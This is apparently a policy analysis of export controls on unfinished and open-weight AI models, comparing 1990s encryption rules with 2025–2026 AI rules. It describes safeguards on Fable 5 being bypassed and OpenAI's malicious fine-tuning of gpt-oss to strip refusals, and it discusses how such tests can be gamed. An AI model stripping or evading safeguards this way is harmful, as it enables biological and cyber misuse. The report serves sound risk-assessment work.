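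Customs officers class a disassembled gearbox as a gearbox if all the pieces arrive together, but they may class pieces that arrive separately as separate goods, so the importer can sometimes change the classification by splitting the shipment. Splitting the shipment has no advantage under the arms rules, because each specially designed part needs its own licence and only the bolts and washers are exempt.

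Under the releases, the law can also treat two identical objects differently. A foundry that designed its housing for both military and civilian helicopters, and kept records showing this, could export it without an arms licence. A competitor that designed the same housing only for the military helicopter would need a licence, at least until the civilian helicopter reached production and the third release applied. For years, export lawyers have faced a version of the problem Justice Thomas saw in the gun rule's treatment of identical receivers.

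### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the first American export control on AI model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Officials would normally refuse a licence, but companies based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries and territories could export without one if they met security conditions. The rule also restricted exports of advanced AI chips.

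The Bureau chose computation as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's ability but acknowledged that better measures might appear. The Bureau was strict because a thief who copied the weights once could send them anywhere. It did not restrict use abroad through a website or programming interface, since users would never hold the weights.

The rule left out open-weight models. The Bureau's reasons were that it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, that the best were weaker than the best closed models, and that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". The rule also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than someone would need to match the best open-weight model, because there is little point in restricting an ability that people can download. Each strong open release could therefore exempt more closed models.

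The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* did account for finishing work. It counted the operations used in fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so a developer couldn't stay under the limit by relabelling the last part of the training. Its provision for foreign-made models, which applied if the data centre used certain controlled chips or computers, also covered models that someone had further trained or modified.

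The rule covered a model derived from published weights only if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of a larger total. Lawyers disagreed about which total this meant. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reads it as the model's total training, while ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reads it as the training used for the most advanced open-weight model. The text refers the reader to "Note 2", but there were two notes with that number.

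The ambiguity matters only for very large models. For the hypothetical release, both readings give a limit of at least 2.5×10^25 operations, about 2,700 times what the buyer uses in 40 hours, so the rule would not have covered the completed model. The Bureau wanted to protect people who fine-tune open models for beneficial uses, but a limit based on the amount of computing protects anyone who stays below it, whatever their purpose.

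The rule's treatment of training data came closer to counting the means of completion. Suppose a developer trained a small model with 10^24 operations, mostly on unpublished text generated by a private model that took 2×10^26 operations to train. The developer would have had to add the computation used to train the private model and generate the text, which would have put the small model over the limit. This was sensible, because data can carry the results of large computations from one model to another. But the requirement applied only to unpublished data, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the dataset.

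None of this had much practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted soon afterwards that the department had not yet published a formal repeal, so the rule remained in the regulations although enforcement staff had been told to ignore it. That August, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

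### The directive of June 2026

Thirteen months later, the government returned to export control with a letter to one company. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either one "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

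Exports in this sense include "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign users in New York as well as Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained the decision the same day.

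The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison is the right one to make, because withdrawing one model achieves little if other available models can do the same thing.

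The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to named organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 while the public could not use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This fits the usual practice of export control, which has always judged the recipient as well as the item. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless coding requests.

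The directive's main advantage over a published rule was speed, and it involved little process. In a June letter, members of Congress questioned what appeared to be a significant new use of export authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, the head of the Bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

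### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously supports requiring a licence for every foreigner.

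A more basic problem was that Anthropic's users never received the model. They sent it text and got text back. The Bureau had written in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

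Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that access to a model may eventually transfer much of its ability through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues that the treatment of ordinary software weakens this reply. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the object code that a computer runs, but the rules on deemed exports leave object code out. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code count as source code, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model count as a transfer of the model itself.

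The government might do better to focus on what the model writes. According to the essay, Rozenshtein has suggested that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Just Security also treats a model's answers as a separate problem from its weights, because the answers may give a foreign adversary what it needs. But the June letter named the models, not any answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside.

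These doubts concern hosted models. Sending someone a model's weights probably does transfer technology, but publishing the weights openly takes them outside the rules.

### What export control can do once weights are public

The Commerce Department's export rules don't apply to most published technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The exclusion exists to protect free discussion, and because requiring a licence can't take back what the public already has.

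The exclusion for published material has a perverse result for unfinished models. A developer who privately sold a controlled dataset to ten foreign customers might need ten licences, but one who published it would need none. The exclusion would apply equally to the weights, the training script and the guide in the invented release, so a developer could evade the controls by publishing all three.

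The department has made exceptions before. In 2020 it kept control over computer files for making guns, even once they are posted online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a frame, a receiver or a whole firearm. It also has special rules for published encryption software. The gun exception is narrow because it covers only files that leave the recipient little to do. A training script that comes with its dataset and runs on rented processors with one command would be a fair equivalent, while a research paper describing the method would not. But the gun files produce an object that is itself controlled, and an AI version of the rule would first need to define the dangerous model that the files produce.

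In September 2026, Khawam argued for controls at the right chokepoints, taking the June directive as a starting point. Anthropic could switch off both models within hours because it ran them on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights on June 9, the letter three days later would not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded them from using them.

For a release designed to avoid testing, the most promising targets for regulation are probably the things that someone still controls after publication. One is a dataset or training recipe that the developer keeps private and offers to selected customers, since the exclusion for published information doesn't cover it. Another is the service of completing the model for foreign clients. If a company sends them finished weights that are on a control list, that is a much more ordinary export than letting them type questions into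 a chatbot. If it keeps the weights and sells access, the government faces the same legal difficulty as in June.

Controls on chips are a third possibility, and the 2025 rule relied on them heavily. They matter most when finishing the model takes a large cluster. The buyer in the invented release needs 64 processors for less than two days, and the 2025 rule exempted small quantities of chips to avoid burdening ordinary customers. Controls could raise the price for that buyer, but they are unlikely to stop the work.

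The other obvious point to regulate is just before publication, when a licence could still prevent the first copy. Vagle's argument for building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, published a month after Khawam's, is strongest here. There is also the practical objection that an American licence requirement has little effect on a developer that publishes from Beijing, and GLM-5.2 and its successor came from a Chinese company. The 2025 rule tried to cover foreign models on the basis that the chips that trained them contained American technology, but even that rule stopped applying once the developer published the weights.

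## Encryption software exported with its encryption removed

In the 1990s, American export officials had to deal with software that left the country without encryption but could have it added abroad. Such software is the nearest precedent for an unfinished AI model, because the product was a file that anyone could copy and the missing part was also software. The best-documented case is Kerberos, a login system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT released an export version with the encryption removed, and a programmer in Australia put it back.

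### Why the United States controlled encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It protects businesses and private citizens, but it also hides foreign governments' messages from American intelligence agencies. According to *It Came From Planet Clipper*, a major goal of American policy was to keep strong mass-market encryption from becoming widely available abroad. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of an expert study of encryption policy, adds that requiring companies to ask permission to export also let the government learn what they were building and influence it. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread but hoped to delay it.

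Until late 1996, most encryption was on the State Department's munitions list. The main exception for mass-market software allowed 40-bit keys, which gave weak protection because there were only about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1996 an MIT student found such a key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. Kerberos used 56-bit keys with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published American encryption method. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

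### How Kerberos became Bones

Kerberos lets people prove who they are to many computers on a network without sending each one a password. MIT (1989) released it with a notice that exporting it was assumed to require a licence.

*The Moron's Guide to Kerberos, Version 2.0* relays an account of the export version from Doug Rickard, who worked on the project. In 1988 Rickard was trying to send Kerberos to Bond University in Australia, but the State Department would not allow it with DES encryption included. The team had to remove the encryption routines, every line of code that called them, and even the comments that mentioned them. A colleague, John Kohl, wrote a program called piranha to do this. The recollection is second-hand, but later records agree that the encryption and the calls to it were gone.

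Removing the encryption calls made Bones harder to finish. If the calls had remained, a foreign programmer could have completed the system by adding a DES library. Without them, the programmer also had to work out where each call belonged, and the comments that could have helped were missing too.

In January 1994, Gilmore asked the State Department which export rules applied to Bones, explaining that it contained "no encryption routines or hooks for encryption" (Gilmore, 1994, *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones*). Gilmore complained that officials avoided revealing exactly what people could export so that exporters would be overly cautious. In a formal reply dated February 1, which Gilmore posted online, the department placed Bones under the Commerce Department's more lenient rules but did not grant permission to export it.

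Officials had exempted programs that only check users' identities from the strictest controls. The National Research Council found that only a small part of Kerberos let users encrypt their messages. Most sites nevertheless removed all the encryption, even the part that the login checks needed. As a result, software written for Kerberos could run with Bones instead, but Bones provided no security.

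### How programmers abroad put the encryption back

People soon began looking for the missing encryption code. In April 1990, Hessen asked from Norway where to find a patch that restored the encryption, having heard of one on a site in England or France (Hessen, 1990, *encryption patches to bones.tar.Z*). By late August, Eric Young at Bond University had a working version with DES. Young wrote to Kohl, who forwarded the message to MIT's developers as news on "converting Bones to Kerberos" (Kohl, 1990, *Eric the Young*).

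Young's version, called eBones, became publicly available on September 13. Oxbrow (1990) listed the file sizes in the announcement, *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*. The patch that restored the calls was 16 kilobytes in compressed form, the DES routines were 33, and the whole package was 666. The restored parts therefore made up about 7% of the finished product, although file size is a poor measure of the work involved.

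Young had tested the first release on only one type of computer, and its DES routines did not yet fully match MIT's. To fix the mismatch, Young planned to compare them with a compiled copy of MIT's routines that came with a commercial operating system. According to *Kerberos 4*, American export controls did not apply to the encryption in eBones because Young had written it outside the United States.

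After Young published eBones, nobody else had to repeat the work. This matters for any AI rule based on how much time and money it takes to complete a model. The first person may spend months doing so, but if they publish the result, everyone else can download it for almost nothing.

### Programs with a socket for encryption

Officials were stricter about programs that left a place to add the encryption back. The next version of Kerberos came in two files, one with the encryption and one with everything else. Mamros (1994) explained on the Kerberos mailing list that MIT could not export the second file because it still contained the calls to the encryption, and the rules did not allow "hooks" into which someone could plug encryption.

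The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control over any product with such a socket, even if it contained no encryption. They regarded it as having a latent ability to encrypt. The published regulations did not mention these products, but companies generally understood the practice and did not challenge it.

The National Research Council's *Cryptographic Applications Programming Interfaces* (1996) explains why officials generally refused export licences for programs with a common socket for encryption modules. If American companies sold such programs worldwide, one foreign company could sell a module that fitted them all, and strong encryption would spread on a vast scale. The argument makes sense given the policy's aim, because any customer could install a module, whereas bones took a skilled programmer to finish.

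The practice also affected Americans. One large software company sold its main product in modules and could not find a sensible way to make it exportable, so it gave its American customers weaker encryption too. But Microsoft got approval for a socket in Windows NT 4, which it shipped worldwide with a 40-bit module.

American companies could also get around the controls legally. A company could write a product without encryption and sell the source code to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and sell the result from its own country.

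### Open interfaces and activation keys

In January 2000, the unwritten practice on sockets became a published definition. It describes an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism "designed to allow a customer or other party to insert cryptographic functionality" without the manufacturer's help. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) equates this with a product that engineers called "crypto-with-a-hole". In August 2026, the definition was still in the regulations of BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the 2025 rule on model weights.

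The definition leaves out interfaces that work only with a fixed set of encryption methods. It also leaves out general-purpose interfaces, which accept any kind of module and contain no encryption themselves. The National Research Council had warned that general-purpose interfaces would be hard to control, since one that accepts an encryption module may also accept a file-compression module.

A second definition, "cryptographic activation", covers encryption that is already in the product but switched off. It means a technique that "specifically activates or enables cryptographic capability", using a mechanism that the manufacturer built and tied to one copy or one customer. A licence key based on a serial number is an example.

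In 2000 the Commerce Department controlled both the product with dormant encryption and whatever activated it. The current guidance, BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, is more lenient. It leaves the product outside the main encryption entry until someone activates the encryption, if the lock keeping it dormant is secure. If the lock is not secure, the entry applies from the start.

| Product | Open-interface definition | Activation rule today |
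|---|---|---|
| Bones | Misses it, because it has no place for encryption | Misses it, because it has no encryption to activate |
| Program with an encryption socket that any customer can fill | Catches it | Misses it if the socket is empty |
| Program with a general-purpose socket | Misses it | Misses it if the socket is empty |
| Program that accepts only modules signed by its maker | Misses it, because the maker has to help | Misses it if it contains no encryption |
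| Program with encryption behind a secure licence key | Misses it, if customers can't add their own encryption | Catches it after activation |
| Program with encryption behind a weak lock | Misses it, if customers can't add their own encryption | Catches it immediately |

An open-interface rule would probably cover few AI models. An open-weight model accepts any further training, harmful or harmless, so it resembles a program with a general-purpose interface. The rule might cover a release that includes software built to load one particular missing component.

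The treatment of weak locks is more useful. A little more training can remove a model's refusals, so a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it is much like a program with dormant encryption behind a weak lock. A regulator who followed the activation rule would ignore the refusals and treat the ability as present. But neither rule would cover a model that lacks the ability altogether, as Bones lacked encryption.

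### Bernstein's incomplete program

The best-known court case about these controls also concerned an unfinished program. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. In response to an enquiry, the State Department said he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it or instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995, after Bernstein sued.

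Snuffle could not encrypt anything as written, because it needed a hash function and Bernstein had left that out. A hash function is a common routine that turns any input into a short, fixed-length output. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions of this kind, many of which were public. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle partly to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into encryption.

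On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a computer. The majority answered that a computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas as mathematicians use equations. The rules required a licence before publication, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and provided no court review.

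The dissenting judge thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it rather than read it. The majority called its decision narrow and gave no opinion on object code, the translated version that a machine runs. Object code is probably a closer comparison to model weights than source code is.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision on September 30, 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). A court order held by EFF, a digital-rights group, scheduled the new argument for March 2000, and by then the government had rewritten the rules. The withdrawn decision is therefore evidence of how judges might reason about source code, but it is not binding precedent.

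### The relaxation of 2000

The government had been easing the controls for several years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, jurisdiction over nonmilitary encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department in late 1996, and 56-bit products became easier to export in 1998. On September 16, 1999, the White House announced a much larger change.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) loosened the export rules on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, and could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. People could post freely usable source code online without a review if they sent the government the code's web address or a copy. The ban on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea,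 remained.

The rule's main new exception did not cover products with an open cryptographic interface unless the buyer was a subsidiary of an American company. For nine months, it was therefore easier to export some finished encryption products than some unfinished ones, probably because officials could review the encryption in a finished product but could not know what a customer would add through an open interface. In October the government extended the exception to open-interface products going to the European Union and eight other countries.

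### Why the government retreated

One explanation is that the controls were unworkable. Anyone could copy software, and a survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The eBones package shows that removing encryption from an American program could not stop a foreign programmer from restoring it.

But eBones appeared more than nine years before the retreat, so such workarounds can't have made the whole policy pointless immediately. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad. Most customers wanted ordinary software with encryption built in, not a separate security program from the internet, and few foreign companies sold such software. The council cautioned that few Americans used encryption either, so lack of interest may explain part of the slow uptake abroad.

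The other explanation is that the government changed its priorities. In its questions and answers, it cites market demand, advances in technology, and the need to protect privacy, national security and law enforcement. It also mentions a promise that American exporters would not lose out when the European Union freed its trade in encryption. The White House announced its new policy four months after the *Bernstein* decision, which may have added pressure, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

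The evidence suggests that the controls slowed sales of ordinary commercial products but did little to stop determined users, and that their cost grew as more business moved online.

If the controls failed because people can copy and finish software anywhere, a rule on unfinished AI models would have the same weakness wherever finishing them takes few resources. If the government mainly changed its priorities, a rule on AI could work for some years, but would last only while officials thought the benefits justified the cost to American companies. Competition from Chinese open-weight models could create the same pressure as European competition did.

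Encryption controls could succeed by delaying millions of ordinary users who took whatever came with their software. But a rule on dangerous models has to stop a few people who are looking for help, and they are more like the users who searched for eBones.

### Where the comparison fails

Restoring the encryption took skill, but Young did not have to invent a method because DES was a published standard. The missing part of an AI model may be private and expensive to make, so an unfinished model could be much harder to complete than Bones was.

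That protection disappears if the developer publishes the data and the training script. MIT did not publish a kit for restoring the encryption, and Rickard's account suggests that the team deliberately made restoration harder. A developer trying to avoid testing would release the data and script with the model, which would be equivalent to supplying Young's patch with the program.

It is also easier to tell when an encryption program is complete than when an AI model is. Young could check whether the DES routines gave the same results as MIT's, and officials could see whether a program contained encryption by reading its source code. A model's dangerous ability comes in degrees, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. To learn what others could turn an unfinished model into, a tester may have to try finishing it.

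## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the models. They trained a copy to be more capable of harm, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then tested it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), criticises earlier safety tests of open-weight models for examining only the released version.

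OpenAI's test addresses the problem of unfinished models more directly than any of the legal tests do, because the developer tries to finish the model and measures the result.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

The researchers worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for processor time. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but not build an equally good model from scratch.

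The training was mostly reinforcement learning, with the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. They also trained it in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. The biology training covered web research and specialist questions, with extra practice in the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts. The cybersecurity training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI published only a general account of the training and kept the trained model's weights private.

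Under its safety policy, OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself. The researchers left it out of the test because they thought that gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that modest fine-tuning would not change this.

OpenAI compared the trained model with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" risk in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also compared the trained model with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

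### Larger gains in biology than in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning substantially raised the model's scores on many biology tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the other models on the four main tests.

| Biology test | What it measures | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
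| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an unpublished procedure failed | Worse | Better than all three, as it was before the fine-tuning |

The trained model beat the human expert score of 20% on the long-answer test but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four further tests. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

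Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a web browser, rather than to new biological skill. The released model had scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. A tester who removed the refusals and supplied a browser would therefore have found much of the same danger without teaching the model any biology.

The training did little to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on professional-level challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training, rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, failed every time unless they got hints.

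The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases. Most failures happened because the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, not because it lacked knowledge of hacking. The researchers tried several other methods, but none added more than four percentage points.

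The researchers were not surprised, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks on its own. This limits what a regulator can learn from the study about unfinished models. OpenAI measured how much an attacker could add to a finished product, and an attacker could add more to a model whose developer had skipped most of the post-training. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.3's score on a test of developing software attacks through post-training alone, which included practice on cyber tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Z.ai's budget for this may have been far larger than that of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

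### The release decision and METR's review

The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open-weight models, but would not significantly advance it.

The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with open-weight rivals roughly as released. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival in the same way.

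METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting (METR, 2025). METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account of the review.

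METR's main remaining concern was the thresholds for a High rating in biology. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had set these internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore learn that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to High. If a law relied on this kind of test, a developer could fine-tune its model rigorously and still pass by choosing a lenient threshold.

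### What a passing result can prove

A(B, t) is the highest level of dangerous ability that anyone could give a published model by time t with budget B, which includes skill and data as well as money. An ordinary safety test measures roughly A(0, t) on the day of release. The score S from malicious fine-tuning with a chosen budget is a lower bound on A for that budget, apart from measurement error. A grows as budgets rise and methods improve.

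A failing result is strong evidence, because the testers have shown that someone with their budget can make the model dangerous. A passing result is weaker evidence, because a better team or later methods might raise the model's score further. For example, if the danger threshold is 60, a model that scores 35 as released and 52 after the developer's fine-tuning would pass. A better team might reach 58 for the same money, and 66 with next year's methods. The model would then be dangerous despite having passed a test much better than the usual one.

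Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their fine-tuning may not have made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could be. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were basic. More pre-training might also have added knowledge, including the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than prompt-based tests. That seems right for attackers with less skill, data and money than the testers, but the result is not an upper bound on what a stronger team could do.

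### Whose budget to assume

The budget OpenAI assumed was at least 130 times the $7,680 that the buyer in the invented release spends on processors, so the test would cover most individuals and small groups. But METR points out that it left out richer organisations, even ones with no harmful purpose. If a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then published the weights, OpenAI's test would not have covered the resulting model.

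That would repeat what happened with eBones, where one programmer did the work and everyone else could download the result. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly says that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and then publish a version that ordinary users can run. The relevant budget may therefore be that of the richest person or company likely to publish a completed model, which is much harder to estimate than a typical criminal's.

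Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. They thought needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network, but a well-funded attacker could search public code for flaws that way. Repeated attempts may also be getting cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task on tasks it solved reliably. At that price, 367 attempts would cost about $103, though harder tasks would presumably cost more.

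A short test could also make a model's built-in protections look stronger than they are. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. If a developer stopped its test while the defences still held, an attacker could keep training past that point.

Even if a law fixed the budget, a developer that wanted to pass could still influence the result by choosing weak training data, or by leaving out a dataset it planned to publish for completing the model. Testers would need to use everything the developer intended to supply, and preferably anything useful it had kept private. OpenAI gave METR a detailed description of its training data, which let the reviewers suggest improvements.

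### Cheap gains after training

Well before gpt-oss, researchers had reason to expect large gains from work done after a model's original training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or fine-tuning it on better data. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same result. If an improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

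Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 on at least some tests, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. In one case, researchers taught a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, using about 0.1% of the computation it took to train the model. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

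The hypothetical release is at the low end of this range, since its 40 hours of fine-tuning add about 0.01% to the original computation. One technique in the review added about the same percentage and had a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had limited confidence in each individual estimate, and did not count the cost of labour. Many of the gains were also confined to one kind of task, so a gain of 5 does not necessarily mean a generally better model. It could still make a model less safe, because a dangerous ability can be narrow too. They suggested that developers leave a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at an ability level below the one they consider hazardous.

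Their figures come from models that are now old. Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about 10 on three science and mathematics tests. The work behind that gain may have taken substantial computation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation overall than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The finding that later work uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training may therefore no longer hold for leading companies.

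gpt-oss already had this kind of training when OpenAI tested it, so an attacker could not gain the same improvement again. A developer that published a strong base model without it would leave the whole gain for others to collect, and could shorten their work by supplying the data. Useful data may also come from someone else's open model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company behind Inkling, a recent open-weight model, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in its final phase of training.

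It is hard to say how quickly a passing result goes out of date. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three or four each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of about 60. These estimates cover training as a whole, and fine-tuning may follow a different trend. If it followed the same trend, a $1 million fine-tuning job would cost about $250,000 to $330,000 a year later on the lower estimates, and about $17,000 on the highest.

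### A comparison that ages

OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other models available in the summer of 2025, and newer models soon surpassed them. By December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was describing models that outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, a skill close to the area where the fine-tuned gpt-oss had fallen short.

Cyber ability also rose. In August 2026, British and American government testers reported on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They used a different simulated network from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a year earlier no model had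 completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

As a result, gpt-oss now adds very little to what people can download, and a new model could be far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still pass the same kind of comparison. If ten developers each released a model two points more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully report a small increase, but together they would raise the danger by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute limit would solve the problem, but outsiders could check whether a model stayed within it only if the developer published the limit, and OpenAI did not publish one.

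### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the model Inkling on July 15, 2026. Axios reported that day that people could already download the weights or fine-tune the model through Tinker, a fine-tuning service the company sells.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test of the company's Inkling model: internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. One of the outside organisations, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It called such a finding "important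 but not sufficient", and said it had also considered whether being able to customise Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

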